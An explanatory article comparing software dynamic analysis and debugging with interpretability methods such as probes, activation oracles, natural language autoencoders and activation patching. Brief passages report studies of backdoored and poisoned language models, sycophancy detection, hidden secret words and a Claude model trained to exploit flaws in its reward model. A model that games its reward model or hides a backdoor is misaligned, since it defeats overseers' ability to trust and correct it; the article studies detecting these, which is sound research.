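# Dynamic Analysis, Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution Compared with Methods for Studying Neural Networks

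## What a program or a network shows only when it runs

Dynamic analysis means running a program and observing or altering the run, while static analysis means studying its code without running it. Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code, use both. They also have tools that choose inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and keeps the ones that reveal something new. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead the program to a given point. Researchers who study neural networks similarly record a network's internal values, overwrite them in the middle of a run, and search for inputs that bring out unusual behaviour. How similar these methods are depends on what programs and networks are made of.

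### Instructions and weights

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of simple instructions for the processor. One instruction might add two values, and another might copy a value from memory into a register, one of the few small slots that the processor works on directly. A jump instruction sends the processor to a different place in the code, and a jump that depends on a comparison is called a branch. The program state is the values of all variables and memory at one moment. The execution path is the sequence of branch decisions that the program takes on one input. Compilers usually drop the programmer's names for variables and functions, so someone reading the binary can see that an instruction adds 5 to a value but has to work out what that value represents.

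A language model is also a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a procedure for using them, called the architecture. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A series of layers then transforms these vectors, mostly by multiplying them by matrices of weights. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. At the end, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time. Even the toy one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article in the AI company Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread series, has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, vectors of 256 numbers and 2.9 million weights.

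An automatic training procedure adjusts these weights until the outputs fit the training data, so people specify how models learn but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Still, a trained network is a finite object that computes something, and one can try to take it apart. The field that does so, mechanistic interpretability, borrowed its self-image from reverse engineering quite early. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set out the parallels in a table:

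| Ordinary software | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| The compiled binary | The weights |
| The processor or virtual machine that runs it | The architecture |
| What memory holds during a run (program state) | The activations in each layer |
| One variable, or its place in memory | One neuron, or a feature direction |

A neuron here is a single position in a layer's activations, and a feature direction is a combination of positions that together represent one property of the input. The last row is the weakest comparison, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing each, partly because that is convenient for programmers and suits the hardware. With neurons that respond to several things, the researcher has to work out how to divide the activations into meaningful pieces before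 asking what any piece means.

### Reading and running

*Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2018) uses a small teaching example to show a strength and a limitation of static analysis. Suppose that at some point in a program x may be 3, 5 or 7 and y may be 9, 11 or 13. The next statement copies x into y and then adds one to x. Without running the program, the analyst can conclude that x is now 4, 6 or 8 and y is 3, 5 or 7, and this holds for every possible run. But x is now always exactly one more than y, and listing each variable's possible values separately doesn't record that relationship. The analysis therefore has to allow for x = 4 with y = 7, which no run produces. A single run gives the exact values of x and y for one input, but doesn't show what they would be for any other.

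The usual static tools are a disassembler, which turns a binary back into readable instructions, and a decompiler, which tries to reconstruct source code from those instructions. The main dynamic tool is a debugger, which pauses a running program and lets the analyst inspect and change its state. Bletsch (2024) explains in *Reverse Engineering*, a set of Duke University course slides, that analysts want both kinds of tool because a disassembler gives a good overview but leaves the reader to execute the program mentally, and some code does not disassemble correctly.

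The reverse engineer Itay Yona and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda apply the same division to networks in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's write-up of a conversation between them. They compare static analysis to analysis of a network's weights, and dynamic analysis to analysis of the model on various inputs.

### What the reader of a binary misses

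A program's file does not always contain all of its code in readable form. Malware writers often scramble most of a program and include a short routine that unscrambles it in memory once it starts. A disassembler run on the file shows only that routine and a block of what looks like random data. Other programs download part of their code after they start. Even legitimate software is incomplete on disk, because the operating system fills in the addresses of shared library functions only at start-up.

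Indirect jumps are also hard to follow from the code alone. A direct jump carries its destination in the instruction, but an indirect jump takes it from a register or from memory, so the reader must work out what value will be there. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda made this harder by replacing plain destinations with opaque constants, stretches of code that always produce the same number but in a way that a static tool cannot determine. One version hides a logic puzzle (an instance of the 3-satisfiability problem) that has no solution. Finding the exact number from the code alone requires proving that the puzzle is unsolvable, which can be very hard in general. The processor only has to evaluate the formula for one set of values to get the number and jump. Moser and colleagues concluded that dynamic analysis is a necessary complement to static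 analysis, because it monitors the instructions that a program actually executes.

Running a program also shows how it depends on data from outside. Bletsch gives the example of a program that prints "You are not authorized." and stops. Instead of disassembling it, Bletsch runs it under strace, a Linux tool that logs a program's requests to the operating system. Near the end of the log, the program tries to open a file called .hidden_authorization_file and fails. Bletsch creates the file, and the program works. An analyst might have found the file name by reading the binary, but could not have learned from it whether the file exists on a given machine or what it contains. Bletsch points out that if the program had also checked the file's contents, strace would have shown it reading the file but not checking what it read, and the analyst would have had to go back to the disassembler or the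 debugger.

### What the reader of weights misses

An ordinary network file contains all the weights, with no scrambled section or hidden jump targets. A weight determines how strongly one activation affects a later one, but its value is uninformative until one knows what the two activations represent. Olah compares this to the statement y = x + 5, which is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are.

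Reading a network's weights without running it can mislead even a careful reader. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in an image classifier that detect boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions. Texture detectors two layers back excite such a neuron in some images and inhibit it in others. These effects cancelled out when the researchers multiplied the weight matrices between the layers without using an image, so the result wrongly suggested that the texture detectors hardly affected the neuron.

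The other case comes from Anthropic's one-layer model, which can complete the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE. Researchers looked at how strongly the token "IN" pushes the model towards each possible next token through the direct connection. The largest weight was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is a by-product of storing many connections in few numbers. The researchers could tell only by measuring each weight's effect on about 537 million tokens of text, where the "utions" weight had roughly a thousandth of the effect of the strongest weights from the same token. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the sensible ones, but someone who has only the weights cannot tell when their size is misleading.

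Methods that aim to explain the weights themselves therefore tend to run the network too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces. To find these pieces, they checked which ones they could remove on each input without changing the output.

Reading a network's weights without running it became much more feasible in 2026. In November, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could look at the raw weights of a small game-playing network, with no tools, and name the game. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) got the same result in 12 of 12 attempts in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights to identify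 the game. On three new games of their own, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works. They also gave Astra small language models, some of which carried planted malicious behaviour. It picked out the bad model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning happened during the original training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from extra training afterwards, but it never found the trigger, the input that switches the behaviour on.

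In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) moved an image classifier's four vehicle classes to different outputs and gave the weights to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model correctly identified that those four outputs belong together. But it named them according to the usual label order of a famous dataset, and got every pair of classes it interpreted wrong. These results come mostly from single runs, but they fit those of Goworek and colleagues well. The structure was in the weights, but the model supplied the meaning from memory.

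One of Takehi and colleagues' tests compares reading a network's weights with running it, using the same models. Astra had to say which of two small language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its user). *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. The experimenters then let it run up to 16 texts through the models and see only the attention patterns, which show which earlier tokens a model draws on at each point (Honnibal, 2026, *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*). It was right in all three attempts, but Maier notes that random guessing would achieve this one time in eight, so the result is only suggestive.

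Static reading has succeeded completely on some networks whose weights language models wrote directly, without training. One of these models, Astra, wrote a network that plays the game Breakout. Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate that network into ordinary code without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models did as well on Breakout networks that three other language models had written. But only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network were non-zero, and they implemented a plan that Astra had made beforehand, so the network was a compiled program in the form of a network. Yona advises reverse engineers to get into the mindset of whoever wrote the program, which is possible for Astra's network but not for a trained one, because nobody wrote its weights.

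A model can also learn to work through a network's arithmetic. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to take in the weights of tiny networks and predict their outputs on given inputs, with 99.0% accuracy on networks it had not seen. This is Bletsch's mental execution done well. Each prediction, like a run of the network, gives the output for one input.

### Seeing everything and understanding little of it

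Someone who runs a network on their own machine can read every activation without knowing what any of them means. Voss and colleagues made the same point about weights and gradients. With programs, the difficulty is mostly in getting to see the state, since a program can scramble itself or check for a debugger. Once visible, the values are often easy to recognise. A byte of 77 in a text buffer is the letter M, whereas an activation of 0.77 at position 112 of layer 9 has no such standard meaning. Yona called this a big disanalogy between the fields, because software represents its inputs in standard ways that are easy to identify, while finding the representations in a network takes a lot of work.

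### A specimen program

It helps to have one subject whose secret is known, so that one can see what each method would and would not uncover. The specimen here takes eight bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and returns their sum. If the first four bytes spell MAGI, it returns 0 instead. Version A checks the letters one at a time:

```
if b[0] == 'M':
    if b[1] == 'A':
        if b[2] == 'G':
            if b[3] == 'I':
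                return 0
return b[0] + b[1] + ... + b[7]
```

Version B joins the four bytes into one 32-bit number and makes a single comparison:

```
if join(b[0], b[1], b[2], b[3]) == 0x4D414749:
    return 0
return b[0] + b[1] + ... + b[7]
```

The constant is the codes of the four letters (4D, 41, 47 and 49 in hexadecimal) written side by side. Anyone who can read the program's code sees the secret at once. The interesting case is when the analyst cannot read it, because the code is scrambled or because the same behaviour is encoded somewhere in a network's few billion weights.

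The two versions return the same answer on all 2^64 possible inputs, so they look identical from outside. About one random input in 4.3 billion starts with MAGI, so a tester who tries a million random inputs has roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting one. Even an output of 0 proves nothing, because the correct sum of eight zero bytes is also 0.

The two versions differ a lot internally. Version A gets one step further for each correct letter, and a run leaves traces of that progress. Yona describes a real attack on a check that goes through a string byte by byte. By timing the check precisely, the attacker learns how many characters are right so far and can guess them one by one. Against version A, this takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Version B gets no further with three correct letters than with none. One of Bletsch's exercises has a similar check, in which the decisive instruction,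 `cmp ax,4756h`, compares two bytes with a constant at once.

An analyst who can only run the specimen would begin by recording which branches it takes, which values it compares, or, in a network, which activations appear. The analyst would then alter a run, for instance by forcing the comparison to succeed and watching the output drop to 0. This shows what the branch does, but not which input would reach it. To find that input, the analyst has to search, by trying many inputs and following any sign of progress, or solve, by writing down the condition the input must meet and computing bytes that satisfy it. All of this assumes that the subject behaves the same under observation, so the analyst must also allow for concealment. Nearly all of the 2^64 possible inputs will still be untested, so the analyst must also estimate what those runs might have shown.

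## Recording what happens inside a run

The simplest way to record part of a run is to pause the program in a debugger. The analyst sets a breakpoint on an instruction, and the program stops when it gets there. According to Apple's *Stopping and Continuing*, a chapter of the GDB debugger manual, the analyst may then examine and change variables, and add or remove breakpoints, before resuming the program.

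The difficulty lies in choosing where to stop, since a large program contains millions of instructions. Yona's example in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is a copy of Photoshop that demands a serial number. The analyst doesn't know where the check is, but does know that a wrong number brings up an error window. A Windows program has to ask the system to open such a window, here by calling a function named MessageBoxA. So the analyst works backwards from the window:

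1. Set a breakpoint on every call to MessageBoxA.
2. Enter a wrong serial number. The breakpoint that triggers identifies the call that opens this particular window.
3. Read the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not yet finished. The newest function opens the window, the next one called that function, and so on back to the start of the program.

The function that compared the numbers may be missing from the stack because it has already returned "wrong", but the function that called it is usually still there. The analyst now has a handful of functions to read instead of many thousands, and can set an earlier breakpoint in one of them, enter the number again and step through to the comparison.

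All this takes mainly the analyst's time. The analyst can see that it has failed when no breakpoint triggers, for instance because the program draws its own error window. Bletsch warns about a less obvious problem, which is that a program sometimes runs in a subtly different environment under a debugger.

### Logging instructions and system calls

An analyst who does not know where to pause the program can log everything instead. Instrumentation tools insert code into a running program to record each instruction and the values it works on. One trace of version B of the specimen is enough to find the whole word, because the program compares the first four bytes of any input with 0x4D414749, which is MAGI in ASCII. Version A takes more runs, because it checks one letter at a time and a trace records only the instructions that ran. If the input starts with X, the program compares X with M and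 goes straight to the sum, so the trace reveals only the M. The analyst then has to put M first and run the program again to find the next letter, and needs four runs to get the whole word.

Full traces are enormous and slow to record. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) add that instrumenting all of a program's code is complex, especially if the program modifies itself.

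A sandbox produces a much shorter log. It is an isolated machine, often a virtual one, where analysts run suspicious software and record its network traffic and its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. Bletsch's reason for recording these is that a program cannot open a file or contact a server without going through the operating system. If malware downloads its real code after starting, the log contains the address it downloaded from.

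But the specimen's check happens entirely in memory, so the log is the same with MAGI and without it, apart from the printed result. In another of Bletsch's examples, a signing program rejected an altered grading script, so it had to be checking the script somehow, yet the log had no line in which it opened the script. The log ruled out the obvious explanation but didn't provide another.

### Following the input

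Taint analysis is a way to find out which values in a run came from the input. The tool marks the input bytes as tainted and, at each instruction, marks the result as tainted if it was computed from anything tainted. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, work through a three-line program with the input 20:

| Statement | Result | Tainted |
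|---|---|---|
| x := 2 × input | x = 40 | yes |
| y := 5 + x | y = 45 | yes |
| jump to instruction y | the tool halts the program | |

The tool halts because the analyst chose a rule against jumping to tainted addresses. Many attackers take over a program by causing such a jump. The analyst also chooses which inputs count as tainted and how the marks spread. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2023) report that this tracking makes large programs run more than ten times slower.

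A tool can mark too much or too little. Programs often set a register to zero by XORing it with itself, and a simple tool marks that zero as tainted although no input can change it. A tool can also miss the input's influence when the input selects an entry from a table of addresses. The entry itself did not come from the input, so a tool that looks only at the stored value leaves it unmarked, and an attacker can use it to steer the program. A tool that marks everything read from a tainted position catches this case, but it also raises an alarm on nearly every run of the network tool tcpdump, which legitimately uses the first byte of a packet to pick a printing function.

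Branches cause a deeper problem, which occurs in the specimen. On an ordinary input, the tool correctly marks the sum as derived from all eight bytes. On an input that starts with MAGI, the result is the constant 0, which the tool leaves unmarked even though the first four input bytes determined it. Schwartz and colleagues explain that no single run can reveal this kind of dependence, because detecting it requires knowing what the program does on the other branch. They suggest adding static analysis.

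In a language model, taint analysis would mark almost everything. Standard attention mixes some of every earlier token into each position, so after one layer each activation depends on all the text before it. It is more useful to measure how much an activation depends on each token, which researchers usually do by changing something, for example by copying in an activation from another run.

### Repeating the same run

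Bugs and malware do not always behave the same way twice. Record-and-replay tools make a single run repeatable. O'Callahan and colleagues built rr, which relies on processors being mostly deterministic. It records the results of system calls and the exact moments at which outside events interrupted the program. During replay, it writes the recorded results into memory at the right points instead of, for example, opening files again. Memory and registers then match the original run almost exactly.

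The analyst can now stop at the error window and run the program in reverse to the comparison that caused it, without having to reproduce the failure. The GDB manual (Free Software Foundation, 2024) lists reverse execution and replay among the debugger's own features.

rr slows programs that do little in parallel by less than a factor of two. It runs only one thread (one strand of a program's work) at a time, so highly parallel programs slow down a lot, and certain bugs that occur only when two processor cores act at once never appear. Its logs are large, according to *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019). Replaying a language model's run mostly means saving the tokens and feeding them in again, although small numerical differences between machines can still change a choice between nearly tied options.

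### Saving activations and labelling them

To record a network's run, researchers attach a function that copies a layer's output as the model computes it. They usually save the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, saving it at every layer takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a transcript of 10,000 tokens. So researchers save only a few layers and positions, and may leave out ones they need.

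Researchers still have to interpret the saved numbers. One old method is to run the network over a large collection of texts or images and find the inputs that activate each unit most, which takes a single pass for all units. If a unit's top twenty texts are all about tennis, the researcher labels it "tennis". The label may fit only the inputs that activate the unit most, which researchers can discover by checking inputs that activate it moderately. The collection also limits what they can find, because a unit that responds only to the word "MAGI" would get a meaningless label if the word never occurs in the collection.

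With a linear probe, the researcher starts from a property instead, such as whether a statement is true. They collect activations from true and false statements and fit a weight for each position in the activation vector, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Probes take very little compute to run, but they need labelled examples. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, could not fit probes for the favourite foods and sports of 100 fictional people, because often only three to five people shared an answer. A probe that finds nothing scores near chance on new examples, but one that has picked up something correlated with the property scores well until the correlation breaks.

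The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from the middle of the model, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final step, which turns a vector into scores for every token. This produces a ranked list of tokens that is often sensible in late layers and nonsense in early ones. The method works well for ideas that a single token can express, such as the next word, but not for ideas like "the user is probably not a native speaker".

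Sparse autoencoders learn a vocabulary of their own. They approximate each activation h as a sum of learned directions,

$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n,$

where b is a constant vector, n is often in the tens of thousands or more, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one activation. Training rewards a close approximation that uses few directions. The researcher chooses the layer, the number of directions and the training text, and then labels each direction from its top inputs, with the same risks as before. Part of the failure is measurable, as the difference between h and the sum. A concept that never got its own direction is harder to notice.

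### Asking a model to describe an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

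$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its size. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activation. It took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, the target models hinted at a secret word they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

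Activation oracles often give wrong answers, and they aren't trained to express doubt. The question can also suggest an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends them for complicated, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked, but not as the best tool for everything.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method starts with three copies of a language model. The first, the target, stays fixed. The second, the verbalizer, receives one of the target's activations in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study and tries to reconstruct the activation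 from those paragraphs alone.

For an activation h and a text z, training minimises the average squared error

$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$

where AR is the reconstructor and every activation has length 1. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

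Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described the information a language model would need to continue them. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the descriptions, which brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. The researchers then trained the two together. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression. The verbalizer chooses words one at a time, so the error cannot flow back through the text as a gradient, and it learned by reinforcement instead. It wrote several descriptions of the same activation, and training made those with the smallest error more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting style. Joint training raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

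For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description then takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally rhymes with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, scaled the difference between them, and added it to the model's real activation at the line break. When the scaling was large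 enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is decent evidence that the activation carried a plan, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit named no number. The user asked for an odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. When "reward" was changed to "penalty" in the description, the matching push made odd answers more common than a random push did. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and the arithmetic.

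The choice of layer matters here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Descriptions from just before the middle layer identified these as flaws in the scoring model. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through included particular habits but not what connected them. A sparse autoencoder at the earlier layer also showed the habits without the connection.

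Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, which helped with secrets that are clearest in early layers. They also tried averaging activations over many tokens to save money. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word was mostly visible at the start of the model's reply. Invented facts became easier to notice, since signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage.

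### Descriptions that are wrong

When a debugger prints 40 for x, that value is right, even if the analyst misunderstands what x is for. An NLA description, however, may mention things that are nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Anyone can catch this error by reading the prompt. There is no similar check for a statement about the model's reasoning, such as that it suspects it is being tested, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

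Such errors are common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic into individual claims and compared them with the source text. For each NLA, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, which can contain guesses that the text never states, but many are invented. For example, where the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different wrong names.

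A model that read only the same descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is expected because training rewards text that lets the reconstructor identify the activation, whether or not the text describes it truthfully. For example, the reconstructor can use even a wrong name to infer that the passage is about a person's name. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports such cases, in which the reconstruction depended on wording whose content was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that descriptions from Chalnev's similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

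The evidence is less clear on whether more training makes the inventions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They also found that the reconstruction error doesn't reward some true and useful statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. In their alternative, the reconstructor recovers the activation from a noisy copy plus the text, and "horizontal" does help. This change preserved most of the descriptions' usefulness and slowed the growth of invented claims.

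Rewarding truth directly works only when done briefly. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones in the last 50 training steps, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting".

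### Information that the model does not use

Information read correctly from a run may still play no part in the behaviour. For example, a program can load a date into memory and never use it. A debugger can check this for one run with a watchpoint, which stops the program whenever an instruction reads or changes a chosen memory location. A watchpoint would not help with a neural network, because later layers multiply the whole activation vector by their weights on every run. A property that a probe finds easily in that vector may have almost no effect on the output.

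Bazzani and Mossing found that a model can hold information it does not use when asked. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The verbalizer, also a language model, may have done some of the inferring, but it saw only the activations, not the essay.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether readings of activations help to explain behaviour. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the parameters a and b. Another model then had to predict whether each of thousands of such edits would change the behaviour. It did no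 better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the NLA descriptions in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers let the predictor read activations but not alter them or the prompt, because altering either would have let it simply run the experiment.

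## Copying internal state from one run into another

An analyst can test whether a value matters by changing it mid-run and observing the outcome. The new value has to be valid for the rest of the system, and another run is a good source of such values. So the analyst looks for two runs that start almost alike but end differently, copies a value from one into the other at the same point, and checks whether the outcome changes.

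Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, copied internal state between runs of a crashing compiler, using a search algorithm called delta debugging. Interpretability researchers do the same with language models and call it activation patching. Their shared experimental design doesn't mean that one method grew out of the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, trace activation patching to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding which intermediate steps pass on an effect.

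### A compiler crash

Version 2.95.2 of GCC, a widely used C compiler, crashed on one short program. Zeller first looked for the part of the program that caused the crash. He used delta debugging, which removed pieces of the text and reran the compiler each time. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, it had narrowed the cause to the characters "+1.0", without which GCC worked.

This doesn't help much with repairing GCC, because the code that handles arithmetic is scattered throughout the compiler. Zeller therefore compared the compiler's memory in two runs, one with "+1.0" in the program and one without it. A debugger paused both runs at the same function, and Zeller's tool, HOWCOME, mapped all the variables and everything their pointers led to. HOWCOME needed the map because a pointer is a memory address, and an address from one run may point to meaningless data in the other.

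HOWCOME made this comparison at three points:

1. At the start, the runs differed in a single value, the name of the input file.
2. In the middle, they differed in 871 places. HOWCOME copied 436 of these differences into the working run, which Zeller calls "a rather insane thing to do", and GCC immediately aborted with a complaint about inconsistent state. Copying the other half did not help either. HOWCOME moved on to smaller groups, and after 44 tests one difference remained: an extra node for the addition, in the tree that GCC uses to represent the program.
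3. Shortly before the crash, they differed in 1,224 places. After 15 tests one pointer remained. It made a node of the tree its own grandchild, and GCC went round this loop until it crashed.

Zeller calls such a sequence a cause-effect chain. The "+1.0" in the file led to the extra node, the node led to the loop, and the loop led to the crash. The mistake was in code that rewrites (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. The code used the same c twice where it needed two separate copies.

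Delta debugging narrows hundreds of differences to one by making the passing and failing runs gradually more alike. At first the passing run contains none of the differences and the failing run contains all of them. The algorithm splits the differences into two groups and tries adding a group to the passing run or removing one from the failing run. An altered run that exits normally replaces the passing run, and one that reproduces the original crash replaces the failing run, so fewer differences remain between the two. Any other result, such as a new error message, counts as unresolved. When the algorithm gets only unresolved results, it tries smaller groups, which keep the altered runs closer to the originals. It stops when every remaining difference matters to the outcome.

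With n differences and no unresolved results, this takes at most log₂ n tests, or about 10 for the 871 differences. If nearly every result is unresolved, it can take n² + 3n tests, or about 760,000. It actually took 44 tests, which is much closer to the best case, and Zeller reports that the worst case never occurs in practice.

Copying state between runs can identify a value that causes a failure without locating the mistake in the code. Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, show this with a small sorting program that correctly turns 9 8 7 into 7 8 9 but turns 11 14 into 0 11. When sorting begins, the two runs differ in 12 values. Copying the failing run's third array entry, a 0, into the working run makes it print 0 8 9. Copying the working run's third entry, a 7, into the failing run makes it print 7 11. The third entry therefore determines whether the failure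 occurs, but the mistake is in the line that calls the sorting function. That line passes a count that is one too high, so the sort includes a third entry when there are only two numbers to sort.

Cleve and Zeller find that line by searching through time for cause transitions, moments when one variable replaces another as the cause. Here, the cause changes from the number of arguments to the third entry at the faulty call. They tested the method on 129 versions of seven small programs, each with one planted mistake. The method pointed exactly to the mistake in about 5% of cases. In 26%, a programmer following its hints would have had to read at most a tenth of the code, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

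### Patching a language model

Zhang and Nanda's example of activation patching uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean prompt) and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted prompt) and record its output.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the first run.

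If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the landmark. Most patches only shift the answer part of the way, so researchers measure the difference between two logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens:

$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$

They then scale the change so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery of the clean behaviour:

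$R = \dfrac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$

For example, if LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, R is 6/8, or 0.75.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. A component might be a whole layer or a single attention head, which is one of the units in a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts.

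| | State-based delta debugging | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs | GCC on a file with and without "+1.0" | A model on two landmarks |
| What the analyst copies | Variables and pointers | Activations |
| Outcome | Original crash, normal exit or unresolved | A shift between two answers |
| Usual search | Large groups, then smaller ones | One component at a time |

Copying state between runs is easier in one respect with networks than with programs, because a standard language model performs the same operations on any two prompts of the same length, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Two runs of a program can take different branches, and there may then be no matching variables to copy. This happened with GCC, where only the failing run reached the faulty code, so Cleve and Zeller could only narrow the search to a nearby line.

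### Copying in each direction

Researchers can copy activations in either direction, as with the values in the sorting example. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call copying from the clean run into the corrupted run "denoising", which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They call the reverse "noising", which tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

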